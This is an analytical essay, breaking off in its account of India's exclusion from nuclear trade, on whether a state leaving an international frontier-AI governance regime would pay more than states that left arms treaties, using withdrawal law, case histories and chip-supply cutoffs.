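# Would leaving an AI governance regime cost a state more than leaving past security treaties?

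## What would it mean to leave an AI regime, and what counts as a cost?

An AI governance regime is an international agreement that limits or supervises the development of advanced artificial intelligence, together with the bodies and supply rules that support it. As of December 2026, no treaty binds any state to limits on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). Researchers have drafted several such agreements, usually with arms control in mind, and anyone who drafts one has to consider that a member may later want to leave.

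States have left arms treaties before, and other governments mostly did little to penalise them. Some writers on AI governance expect leaving an AI regime to cost more. The strongest models need large numbers of advanced AI chips. Firms in a few supplier states control steps in making those chips that others cannot readily replace. If the supplier states belonged to the regime, they could stop selling to a leaver, a state that withdraws while others remain. Members could also refuse it rented computing, access to models that companies run on their own machines, and any other benefits of membership.

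To test whether that expectation is right, we need to know what leaving involves legally and what counts as a cost.

### How a state leaves a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for leaving a treaty, and Finke (2026) applies them to AI in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Under Article 54, a state can leave by following the treaty's own provisions or by getting the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no provision on leaving, Article 56 sets a presumption against withdrawal, which is overcome only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

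Article 62 also lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke suggests that an AI agreement might meet this test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That looks doubtful, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty today would foresee an outsider catching up, as Finke does.

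In practice, a state that may want to leave needs a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave lawfully, usually after notice and sometimes only for stated reasons. Finke examined several arms and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate. None sets criteria for the whole treaty to lapse. Their exit terms mainly cover a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

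Arms treaties often include an "extraordinary events" clause for withdrawal. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and state what the events are. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar clause with six months' notice. The phrase "if it decides" lets the leaving state judge its own reasons, and neither treaty sets up a body with the power to reject them. Other states can still dispute the exit. Finke gives the example of North Korea, saying that the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate.

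The notice period is the time between announcing withdrawal and being free of the treaty's obligations. The other members can use this time to bargain or prepare. Finke proposes a notice period of four months for an AI agreement. That falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

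A state that trains a forbidden model while still a member breaks the treaty, and the other members can respond with sanctions or take the matter to the Security Council. If it instead gives notice and waits out the notice period, it can leave without breaking the treaty. Members that resent its departure may then lack a legal ground for punishing it, but they can usually withdraw benefits they were never obliged to give outsiders.

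### Four kinds of exit cost

Exit cost is what a state loses by leaving, compared with staying. It comes in four kinds, which differ enough that treating them as one causes confusion.

*Withheld benefits* are benefits of membership that the remaining members can deny to a state that leaves. Economists call such benefits excludable. In AI, the main candidate is access to advanced chips. Others are remote access (using chips in another country over the internet), hosted models and shared safety research. Some benefits of a regime are not excludable. If the agreement lowers the risk of a catastrophic AI accident, a state that leaves also enjoys the lower risk for as long as the others keep to the agreement.

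*Penalties* are harms that other states impose because of the exit, such as tariffs, asset freezes or visa bans. They can be hard to distinguish from withheld benefits. A country that bought chips freely before the regime existed will feel a cutoff as a punishment, even if the rules define chip access as a privilege of members. The accounting below counts a cutoff once, as a withheld benefit, wherever access depends on membership.

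*Damaged relations* are the slower harm. Allies trust the departing state less, and its promises carry less weight in the next negotiation. This harm can arise without anyone deciding to impose it, which also makes it hard to measure.

*Lost restraint* means that other states stop limiting themselves. How much restraint is lost depends heavily on who leaves. If the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only around six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. So if China left a joint agreement, the US would have little reason to keep holding back, and China would soon face an American rival without limits. If a small country with few data centres left, hardly anyone would change their plans.

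### Adding it up

Against these costs stands whatever the state gains by being free of the agreement: larger training runs, military uses that the regime forbade, no inspectors. Subtracting the gains gives the net exit cost:

> net exit cost = (value of each withheld benefit × chance that members withhold it), summed over all benefits + penalties + damaged relations + lost restraint − gains from freedom

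A positive result means the state loses more than it gains by leaving. Here is an example with invented numbers, in billions of dollars over five years, for a country that imports all its advanced AI chips.

| Item | Worth to the state if it stays | Chance of losing it | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Rented computing abroad | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Hosted models and shared research | 5 | 40% | 2 |
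| Penalties | | | 3 |
| Damaged relations | | | 4 |
| Lost restraint | | | 5 |
| Gains from freedom | | | −25 |
| **Net exit cost** | | | **10** |

With a 50% chance of a chip cutoff, the country should stay. But if its government thinks the supplier states are bluffing and puts the chance at 10%, the expected loss on chips falls from 15 to 3, even though the chips are worth the same. The net exit cost is then −2, so leaving is the better choice.

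The second column needs the most care, because a benefit counts only if the state would have had it by staying. Suppose export controls already deny this country two-thirds of the chips it wants, and membership does not lift those controls. Staying then secures chips worth 10 instead of 30, so the expected loss is 5 and the net exit cost is zero.

How much China would lose by leaving an AI regime depends partly on whether the regime had lifted US controls on chip exports. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, and that there was a "paucity of orders" for it from Chinese buyers, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China joined a regime that left these controls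 in place and later walked out, it could not count Nvidia's best chips among its losses, since it never had them. It would have a good deal more to lose if the regime lifted the controls for members.

The same test applies to lost restraint. If the other members were about to leave anyway, the state would have lost their restraint even if it had stayed, so that loss is not a cost of leaving.

The gains from freedom depend on the chips that the leaver still has, because permission to train a huge model is worth little to a state without the hardware. To avoid counting the same chips twice, the figure for gains should cover what the state could do after any cutoff, and the figure for chips should cover only the uses that the regime allowed. The losses are also likely to occur together. A government willing to stop chip sales will probably stop cloud rentals too, so a leaver is likely to lose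 most of the list or very little of it, and the expected value of 10 describes an outcome that may never occur.

### What governments have agreed so far

The commitments in force at the end of 2026 would put almost nothing into this equation.

In September, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI is "super intelligence") on risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* confirms that the two governments announced the channel. A state that stopped answering would lose a means of clearing up misunderstandings, which could matter a great deal in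 a crisis, but it would not lose access to chips.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on the technology, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. That account comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weak source for such a significant statement. Bessent was more specific in the interview that Reuters covered. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced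 AI chips, so the supply restrictions and the diplomacy are, for now, proceeding separately.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, has a proper text and more signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the Canadian government also listed six states and described the Call as open to new signatories, so the extra states probably joined later. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

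Signatories of the Call commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut down their models. The text sets no limit on training and contains no penalties or withdrawal clause. A government that lost interest could stop taking part, with some embarrassment. Pax Silica, a US-led grouping of states in the chip supply chain, does not limit AI development either.

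Any comparison with arms treaties therefore has to rely on proposals, existing export controls, and analogies with other regimes. Three proposals roughly show the range.

### Three proposals

The strictest draft is the one Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, and the coalition would try to bring in every other country.

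The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations they use. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the ceiling. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict some AI research, since better algorithms can make up for smaller training runs.

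To attract members to their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For states that hold out, they list export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the state's AI project. These measures are meant to address the danger of a state developing superintelligence outside the agreement, which is the same whether the state has left or never joined. Much of what a state would face for leaving, it would therefore also face for never joining. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

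The Secure Chips Agreement relies much more directly on chip supply. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024; online July 2025) pairs it with an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether states' domestic rules met them. The agreement would require importers to regulate their AI companies and exporters to sell state-of-the-art chips only to compliant states. A state that dropped its safeguards would lose its imports under that same rule.

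Belfield thinks this could work because the AI supply chain is highly concentrated. Many of its steps have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. The scheme assumes that AI progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing. Belfield concedes that significant improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would make the scheme much less compelling.

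Finke assumes that a treaty exists in order to study how it might end. In this scenario, China and the members of NATO sign a treaty that caps the computing power used to train an AI and raises the cap in steps as conditions for safe development are met. AI would keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms. Some states with a smaller but real capacity for frontier AI do not join.

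Finke makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that members hold no keys to one another's AI infrastructure and that only minor material factors bind the great powers. Other writers imagine members holding such keys, so that any of them could halt a defector's work. Without them, the other members could withhold almost no benefits from a great power that left, and its decision would depend on the loss of their restraint, damaged relations and the gains from freedom. Finke names reputation as the main reason to comply, and thinks it would matter most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

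## What have states paid for leaving arms treaties?

Other governments have done very little to punish states for leaving arms treaties. Most of the departing states in the table below did lose something, but usually because their rivals' obligations ended too or because other states punished them for something they did later.

| Exit | Took effect | Imposed for leaving | Lapsed automatically | Rivals' response | Where the main cost came from |
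|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty | June 2002 | Nothing | Limits on both sides' missile defences | Russia abandoned the START II warhead treaty | Leaving |
| North Korea, NPT | January 2003, disputed | At most, the halt of a reactor project | Treaty ban on nuclear weapons, duty to accept inspections | Talks, then UN sanctions from 2006 | Later missile and nuclear tests |
| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | August 2019 | Nothing | Ban on a class of missiles, for both sides | Russia offered a moratorium, then ended it in 2025 | Leaving, though the US said Russia was already in breach |
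| United States, Open Skies Treaty | November 2020 | Nothing | Right to fly over Russia and receive members' images | Russia left as well | Leaving |
| Russia, Open Skies Treaty | December 2021 | Nothing | Right to fly over Europe and Canada | Other members carried on | Leaving |
| Russia, Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | November 2023 | Nothing new | Limits Russia had not observed since 2007 | NATO members suspended the treaty | The invasion of Ukraine |
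| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, landmine ban | December 2025 to February 2026 | Criticism | Ban on anti-personnel mines | Russia had never joined | Leaving, but small so far |

### Exits by the United States and Russia

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from building nationwide missile defences. When President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The following May, during the notice period, the two men signed a new treaty to cut strategic warheads. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. That treaty, which had never come into force, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

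So the United States lost some Russian restraint when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but it is hard to say how much. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a hypersonic glider, as Russia's answer to the American exit. But Soviet engineers had begun work on such a glider in the 1980s, so Russia might have built at least some of these weapons anyway.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaching it with a new cruise missile. When the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, its NATO allies blamed Russia. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region before the United States did, but withdrew the promise in August 2025.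 If the American accusation was right, Russia had already abandoned much of its restraint before the United States left. Only the additional missiles that Russia built because the treaty had ended would count as a cost of leaving.

Members of the Open Skies Treaty may fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and obtain the photographs other members take. The United States lost little by leaving because it has reconnaissance satellites. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee in writing that they would not pass images to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted, and it left too. Of all these cases, this comes closest to a dispute over a withheld benefit, since only members had a right to the images. European states that had stayed in the treaty and had few satellites of their own probably lost more than the United States, because they could no longer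 fly over Russia.

The CFE Treaty of 1990 limited tanks, artillery and aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and stopped providing the treaty's data on its forces. It lost a benefit of membership four years later, when the United States and its NATO allies stopped sending it data on theirs. When Russia formally left in November 2023, it was already under heavy Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine, which would have been in place whether or not it had left.

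The response was mild largely because of how these treaties were designed. The ABM and INF treaties were essentially bilateral, so once one side left, no group of members remained to punish it. The other side could withhold only restraint and information, because the treaties had never provided anything else. The states that left were also nuclear powers, against which sanctions are expensive and often ineffective.

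### Five neighbours leave the landmine ban

Smaller states have also been treated leniently when leaving an arms treaty. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans its members from using, stockpiling, producing or transferring anti-personnel mines. In 2025, five of Russia's neighbours announced that they would leave it. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross criticised them, and Norway, which also borders Russia, said it regretted Finland's decision, but none of the convention's more than 160 parties imposed sanctions.

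The five do face one practical limit. German, British and Canadian troops in the Baltic states may not lay these mines or help anyone else do so, because their countries remain parties to the treaty. Beyond that, it is too early to judge, since Poland's exit took effect only in February 2026 and any damage to its relations with other members would take years to show.

All five are in NATO, and most of the governments that might have punished them are allies that want them well defended against Russia. A small state without such allies might have fared worse.

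### North Korea

Of all exits from arms treaties, North Korea's exit from the NPT seemed the most likely to bring serious consequences. The country was poor, isolated and dependent on outside help, and its exit alarmed almost everyone. North Korea is now under some of the strictest sanctions in the world, but the order of events suggests that they were not imposed because it left the treaty.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and first announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to inspect two suspect sites. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would stay in the treaty and freeze the facilities that could give it plutonium for weapons. In return, the United States would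 arrange the supply of two nuclear power reactors less suited to making weapons material, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), carried out the work, and South Korea and Japan paid most of the cost of the reactors.

The arrangement broke down in October 2002, when American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea denied admitting this. On 14 November KEDO's board decided to stop fuel oil deliveries from December. North Korea then announced that it would restart its frozen reactor, and at the end of December it expelled the inspectors.

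On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, calls the withdrawal illegal because North Korea did not give proper notice. Most governments nevertheless treat the country as a non-party, though DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) reports that some UN documents describe its formal status as uncertain. When the treaty's members next met, in spring 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that they would not have to decide whether it was still a member.

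The IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council on 12 February 2003. The Council discussed it on 9 April and took no action. Instead, China began hosting talks among six governments in August. KEDO suspended the reactor project from 1 December 2003, with about a third of the work done, and formally ended it in 2006. Trade between China and North Korea roughly doubled from 2002 to 2005.

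The UN did not impose sanctions on North Korea until 2006. In July, after North Korea tested several missiles, the Security Council told all states to stop supplying its missile programme. On 14 October, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council banned trade with it in heavy weapons and luxury goods and ordered states to freeze assets linked to its weapons programmes. The October resolution, which came three years and nine months after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, also demanded that it retract the withdrawal.

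North Korea's withdrawal did not cause the loss of the fuel oil, since KEDO had stopped supplying it two months earlier. The withdrawal is a more plausible cause of the loss of the reactors, because North Korea had promised in the Agreed Framework to stay in the treaty. But Washington already regarded that deal as dead, and the project would probably have stopped even if North Korea had remained a party.

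In December 2006 the Security Council also imposed sanctions on Iran for refusing to suspend uranium enrichment, although Iran was still a party to the NPT and had never tested a nuclear weapon. A state could evidently be sanctioned for its nuclear activities without leaving the treaty, and North Korea had gone almost four years without UN sanctions after leaving it.

North Korea's exit and its nuclear tests may have been parts of one plan, and a government that leaves a treaty to build a bomb should take into account the likely punishment for the bomb. But a state that built and tested a bomb while still a member would also have faced sanctions, so membership made less difference than the decision to build and test a bomb. North Korea also kept some bargaining power after leaving. In February 2007, four months after its nuclear test, the other governments in the talks offered it up to a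 million tonnes of heavy fuel oil, or the equivalent in other aid, if it disabled its nuclear facilities.

### Iran's threats to leave

Iran has often threatened to follow North Korea out of the NPT but has not left. On 23 November 2026 its foreign ministry said that Iran was still a party and had not decided to leave, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (*伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出*, 2026).

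Iran has had strong reasons to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Israel and the United States attacked it on 28 February 2026. Flatoff reports that a member of parliament introduced a withdrawal bill a month later, which would also need approval from the Guardian Council, which can veto legislation. Another member submitted an urgent proposal in September, and parliament was still debating the idea in November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the decision would depend on how the United States behaved (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026).

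Analysts who spoke to DW gave several reasons for Iran to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, expected other governments to see withdrawal as a step towards a bomb, which would increase economic pressure and the risk of attack. Withdrawal could also complicate Iran's civilian nuclear work with Russia at the Bushehr power plant, and the three months' notice would give Israel and the United States time to decide what to do. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports that an Iranian member of parliament with similar worries said Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even debating an exit before then could do further harm.

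Some people outside Iran want it to face severe consequences if it leaves. In a 2026 brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank known for its hard line on Iran, Andrea Stricker argued that if Iran withdrew, the United States and Israel must destroy its highly enriched uranium and any remaining nuclear assets. This is one analyst's recommendation, not government policy, but after the war Iran can hardly dismiss it.

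The risk of attack counts as a cost of leaving only to the extent that leaving would increase it. Iran was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 and again in 2026, so staying did not protect it.

Iran can also get some of the benefits of leaving the treaty while remaining a member. In July 2025 its president signed a law suspending inspectors' access to the country. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst, told DW that staying in the treaty while limiting inspections keeps others uncertain about Iran's intentions, and that Iran would lose this advantage if it left. If a member can disregard much of a treaty with little added penalty, it has less reason to leave, and threatening to cut off states that leave does little to change its behaviour. An AI regime whose members could refuse inspections and still buy chips would have the same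 weakness.

### Damaged relations

Lost trust is hard to detect in a single case, so it helps to look at many exits at once. *Damaged Relations*, by the political scientist Schmidt, does this for the multilateral treaties in the UN's public register from 1945 to 2010.

The register contains 1,430 withdrawals from these treaties. Schmidt identified 572 in which a state left on its own while others stayed in. Because one departure often prompts more, Schmidt kept only the first such exit from each treaty, which left 222. For each exit, Schmidt counted how many of the leaver's existing treaties other states ratified each year, since governments that trust a leaver less should join fewer agreements with it.

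Schmidt used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among members of the abandoned treaty with the change among similar non-members. Looking only at members before and after the exit would be misleading, because ratifications also rise and fall for other reasons. In Schmidt's illustration, members go from 1.5 new treaties with the leaver in one period to 0.5 in the next, a fall of 1, while non-members go from 1 to 0.5, a fall of 0.5. The estimated effect of the exit is the difference, a loss of 0.5 treaties per member. In the study itself, Schmidt matched each member with up to five non-members that had similar trade and treaty ties with the leaver over the previous four years.

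Over the seven years after the exit, members ratified on average 7.9% fewer agreements with the state that left, compared with non-members. The gap was 5.3% after one year and reached 9.8% after four. Non-members did not noticeably change their behaviour.

These percentages amount to fairly small numbers of ratifications. A typical treaty in the data had about 25 members. Without an exit, they would together have made 368 such ratifications in seven years. After an exit they made about 339, which is 29 fewer, or little more than one per member. Some of those agreements may have mattered a great deal, but we can't tell which from the count.

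Schmidt argues that members react because the exit breaks a commitment they shared. If leaving simply gave a state a bad reputation, non-members would presumably become more wary of it too. The pattern also makes it less likely that the exit was just a symptom of relations that were already deteriorating. When Schmidt treated each exit as if it had happened two years earlier, members showed no drop in cooperation before the real date.

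Leaving a treaty can also damage cooperation on other subjects. After a state left a security or economic treaty, the other members ratified fewer human rights and environmental agreements with it. Leaving a human rights or environmental treaty had a smaller effect on security and economic agreements. The spillover is weaker when Schmidt removes treaties that belong to both groups, so it is less certain than the main result.

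Schmidt also describes France's 1966 exit from the NATO agreement governing allied forces on one another's territory. President Lyndon Johnson told American officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still pressed for tougher terms with France, and NATO members joined fewer agreements with it over the next few years. The number of new agreements had returned to its earlier level by 1972, after the death of President Charles de Gaulle, who had ordered the exit. Across the whole dataset, however, a change of leader did not reduce the damage.

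The study offers limited evidence about arms control, because only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. It also leaves out bilateral treaties and stops in 2010, so it excludes every exit in the table above except possibly North Korea's. The effect was stronger when a major power left and when the treaty had at least 20 members. Schmidt found no statistically significant link among treaties with fewer than 19 members. If that holds for AI, a state that left a regime of 60 countries would damage more of its relationships than one that left a pact among a few powers.

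*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found a similar pattern among states that left international organisations. Withdrawal was associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. Other states were less likely to sign future treaties with the leaver, and the leaver was less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. But states that left economic organisations suffered only limited material losses on average.

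The damage to relations may not be permanent either. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report in a later policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, that about half of the states that withdraw eventually return to the same organisation. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and is due to leave again at the end of 2026. A government that expects to be let back in may not take the long-term consequences of leaving very seriously.

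### Do states leave only when leaving is cheap?

Looking only at the states that left arms treaties can understate the losses from leaving. Governments usually consider the consequences first, and those that expect to lose heavily tend to stay, so the record doesn't include what they would have lost.

Suppose a treaty has five members, and each would gain $5 billion by leaving but would also lose $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion and $16 billion respectively. The first three leave because they would gain more than they lose. A study of those three would find an average loss of about $2.3 billion, but the average if all five left would be $6.2 billion.

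Because of this selection, exits by willing leavers will usually make the losses from leaving look smaller than they would be for a typical member. Some leavers may still lose a lot, because a government can misjudge or may accept large losses in expectation of even larger gains, as North Korea may have done. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expected to find limited material losses partly because of this selection. They also thought that leavers would find substitutes for what they gave up and might benefit from no longer being bound.

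Schmidt's 7.9% estimate comes only from states that chose to leave, and members with more to lose might have suffered a larger drop. Schmidt's check for falling cooperation before an exit addresses the suspicion that bad relations caused the exit, but it does not solve this problem.

One way to look for the missing cases is to count threats to leave. According to the von Borzyskowski and Vabulas policy brief, governments do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave international organisations. Some presumably decided that leaving would cost too much, while others were bluffing or got what they wanted. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, but stayed after winning lower costs. The 90% figure is consistent with expensive exits, but it does not show that cost kept most of these states in.

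*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen's study of more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, found that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. As a rough comparison, Schmidt's figures show that at least one state had left on its own from 9 of the 244 security treaties (about 4%) and 121 of the 1,049 economic treaties (about 12%). States may stay in security treaties because leaving is dangerous, but they may also stay because many of these treaties require little of them, or because they can stop complying without leaving, as Russia did with the CFE Treaty.

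Iran is probably the most informative case because its government has considered leaving and held back. The harms its politicians and analysts mention are mostly things others might do in response: more economic pressure, an attack during the notice period, less nuclear cooperation. These would not appear in a list of completed exits. The case suggests that a weak state with powerful enemies may expect great harm from leaving an arms treaty, even though the United States left three in two decades without being sanctioned for it.

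The low penalties in the table are a reasonable guide to what the United States might face if it left an AI regime, but a poor one for a state that depends on other members for its chips. The remaining members in those earlier exits never controlled anything the leaver needed as badly as such a state needs chips.

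## Which past agreements made outsiders pay by cutting off supply?

The closest precedents for an AI supply cutoff are the nuclear, chemical and ozone agreements, which restrict trade with states outside them. People who draft AI treaties already use them as models. Scher and colleagues cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear export rules, as a precedent for the chip controls they propose. Belfield describes the Secure Chips Agreement as an "NPT for AI".

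A supply cutoff can keep a state in an agreement only if three conditions hold. The state must not be able to easily replace what it loses. The suppliers must all refuse to sell, because one willing seller can undo the cutoff. And the state must value the lost supply more than whatever it wants to do outside the agreement, or the cutoff will hurt it without changing its policy.

The precedents involve states that stayed outside an agreement, not states that left. India never joined the NPT, and no state has withdrawn from the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol. A state that left would probably suffer more than one that never joined, because its companies would have come to rely on the supply being cut off.

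### How nuclear exporters tied trade to the treaty

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to helping one another develop it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members trade with non-parties. Under Article III.2 (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), members may export fissile material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply to the material. These safeguards are inspections and accounting that would reveal a diversion to weapons. A non-party could therefore buy a foreign reactor and accept inspections there while running a second, uninspected reactor.

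Exporters took almost two decades to close this gap themselves. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium it had made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters began meeting as the Nuclear Suppliers Group in February 1975, according to *Guidelines for nuclear transfers, the Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (2010). The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978) records that the United States and the Soviet Union were among the governments that sent the agency common export guidelines in January 1978.

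Those guidelines required safeguards only on the exported items. The group then held no regular meetings until 1991, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*. In 1992 it agreed that buyers without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, which in practice shut out India, Pakistan and Israel.

Since 2011 the group's guidelines have also limited sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for bombs, to NPT parties in full compliance with the treaty (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies*, 2011). The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own export licences, so trade will depend on treaty membership only as long as suppliers want it to.

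### What suppliers can take back from a leaver

A state that left the NPT would struggle to buy more nuclear equipment, but it would still have what it had already bought. The safeguards agreement a member signs under the treaty normally lasts only while the state remains a member. A state that left could therefore run foreign-built reactors without inspectors.

In Resolution 1887, the UN Security Council (2009) encouraged exporters to put a right of return into their contracts. If the buyer later left its safeguards agreement, or the IAEA's board found it in breach, the supplier could demand back the material and equipment it had provided. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit* notes that the right would also cover any plutonium or enriched uranium the buyer had produced with them. The Council also urged exporters to require that safeguards on such items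 continue after the agreement ended.

The words "encourages" and "urges" leave the choice to each supplier, so what it may reclaim depends on the contract it signed. The Council also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state that leaves remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, but it did not say that it would impose sanctions.

No state has given notice of withdrawal from the NPT since 2009, so nobody has tested any of this. A supplier would have trouble shipping home a reactor that had run for ten years, even if the departing state agreed. The right of return would probably be more useful as a legal reason to stop deliveries of fuel and spare parts, which could be serious for a country that depends on a foreign supplier for both.

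### India's exclusion from nuclear trade

India faced a long cutoff of nuclear supplies but kept finding new sellers of fuel for one plant, the Tarapur power station north of Mumbai. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 nuclear test. The United States had agreed to fuel Tarapur, but a 1978 American law barred such exports to countries that refused safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. France took over the fuel supply in 1982, followed by China in 1995 and Russia in 2001.

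India had more trouble replacing foreign reactor technology. Its nuclear capacity was 640 megawatts in 1973–74 and had not grown by 1979–80, according to official data compiled in *Nuclear Power Generation in India* (2007) by the South Asia Network on Dams, Rivers and People, an Indian NGO. Indian engineers then built largely indigenous reactors at Madras in the mid-1980s and later scaled the design up from 220 to 700 megawatts. They also learned to make heavy water, fuel and enrichment centrifuges. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes these achievements but says India failed to make nuclear power central to its electricity supply. It gives several reasons, including the high upfront cost of plants.

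By the early 2000s, uranium was the only thing India still lacked, according to the Delhi Policy Group's *India's Evolving Nuclear Energy Landscape*. The shortage came suddenly. In 2002, Indian reactors were setting records, with an average capacity factor (output as a share of continuous full-power output) of 89% up to the end of December, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Nuclear Performance Surpasses Previous Records*. Operators then began running the reactors at lower power to save fuel.

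| Year, April to March | Reactors covered | Capacity factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | Heavy-water reactors | 80% |
| 2003–04 | Heavy-water reactors | 72% |
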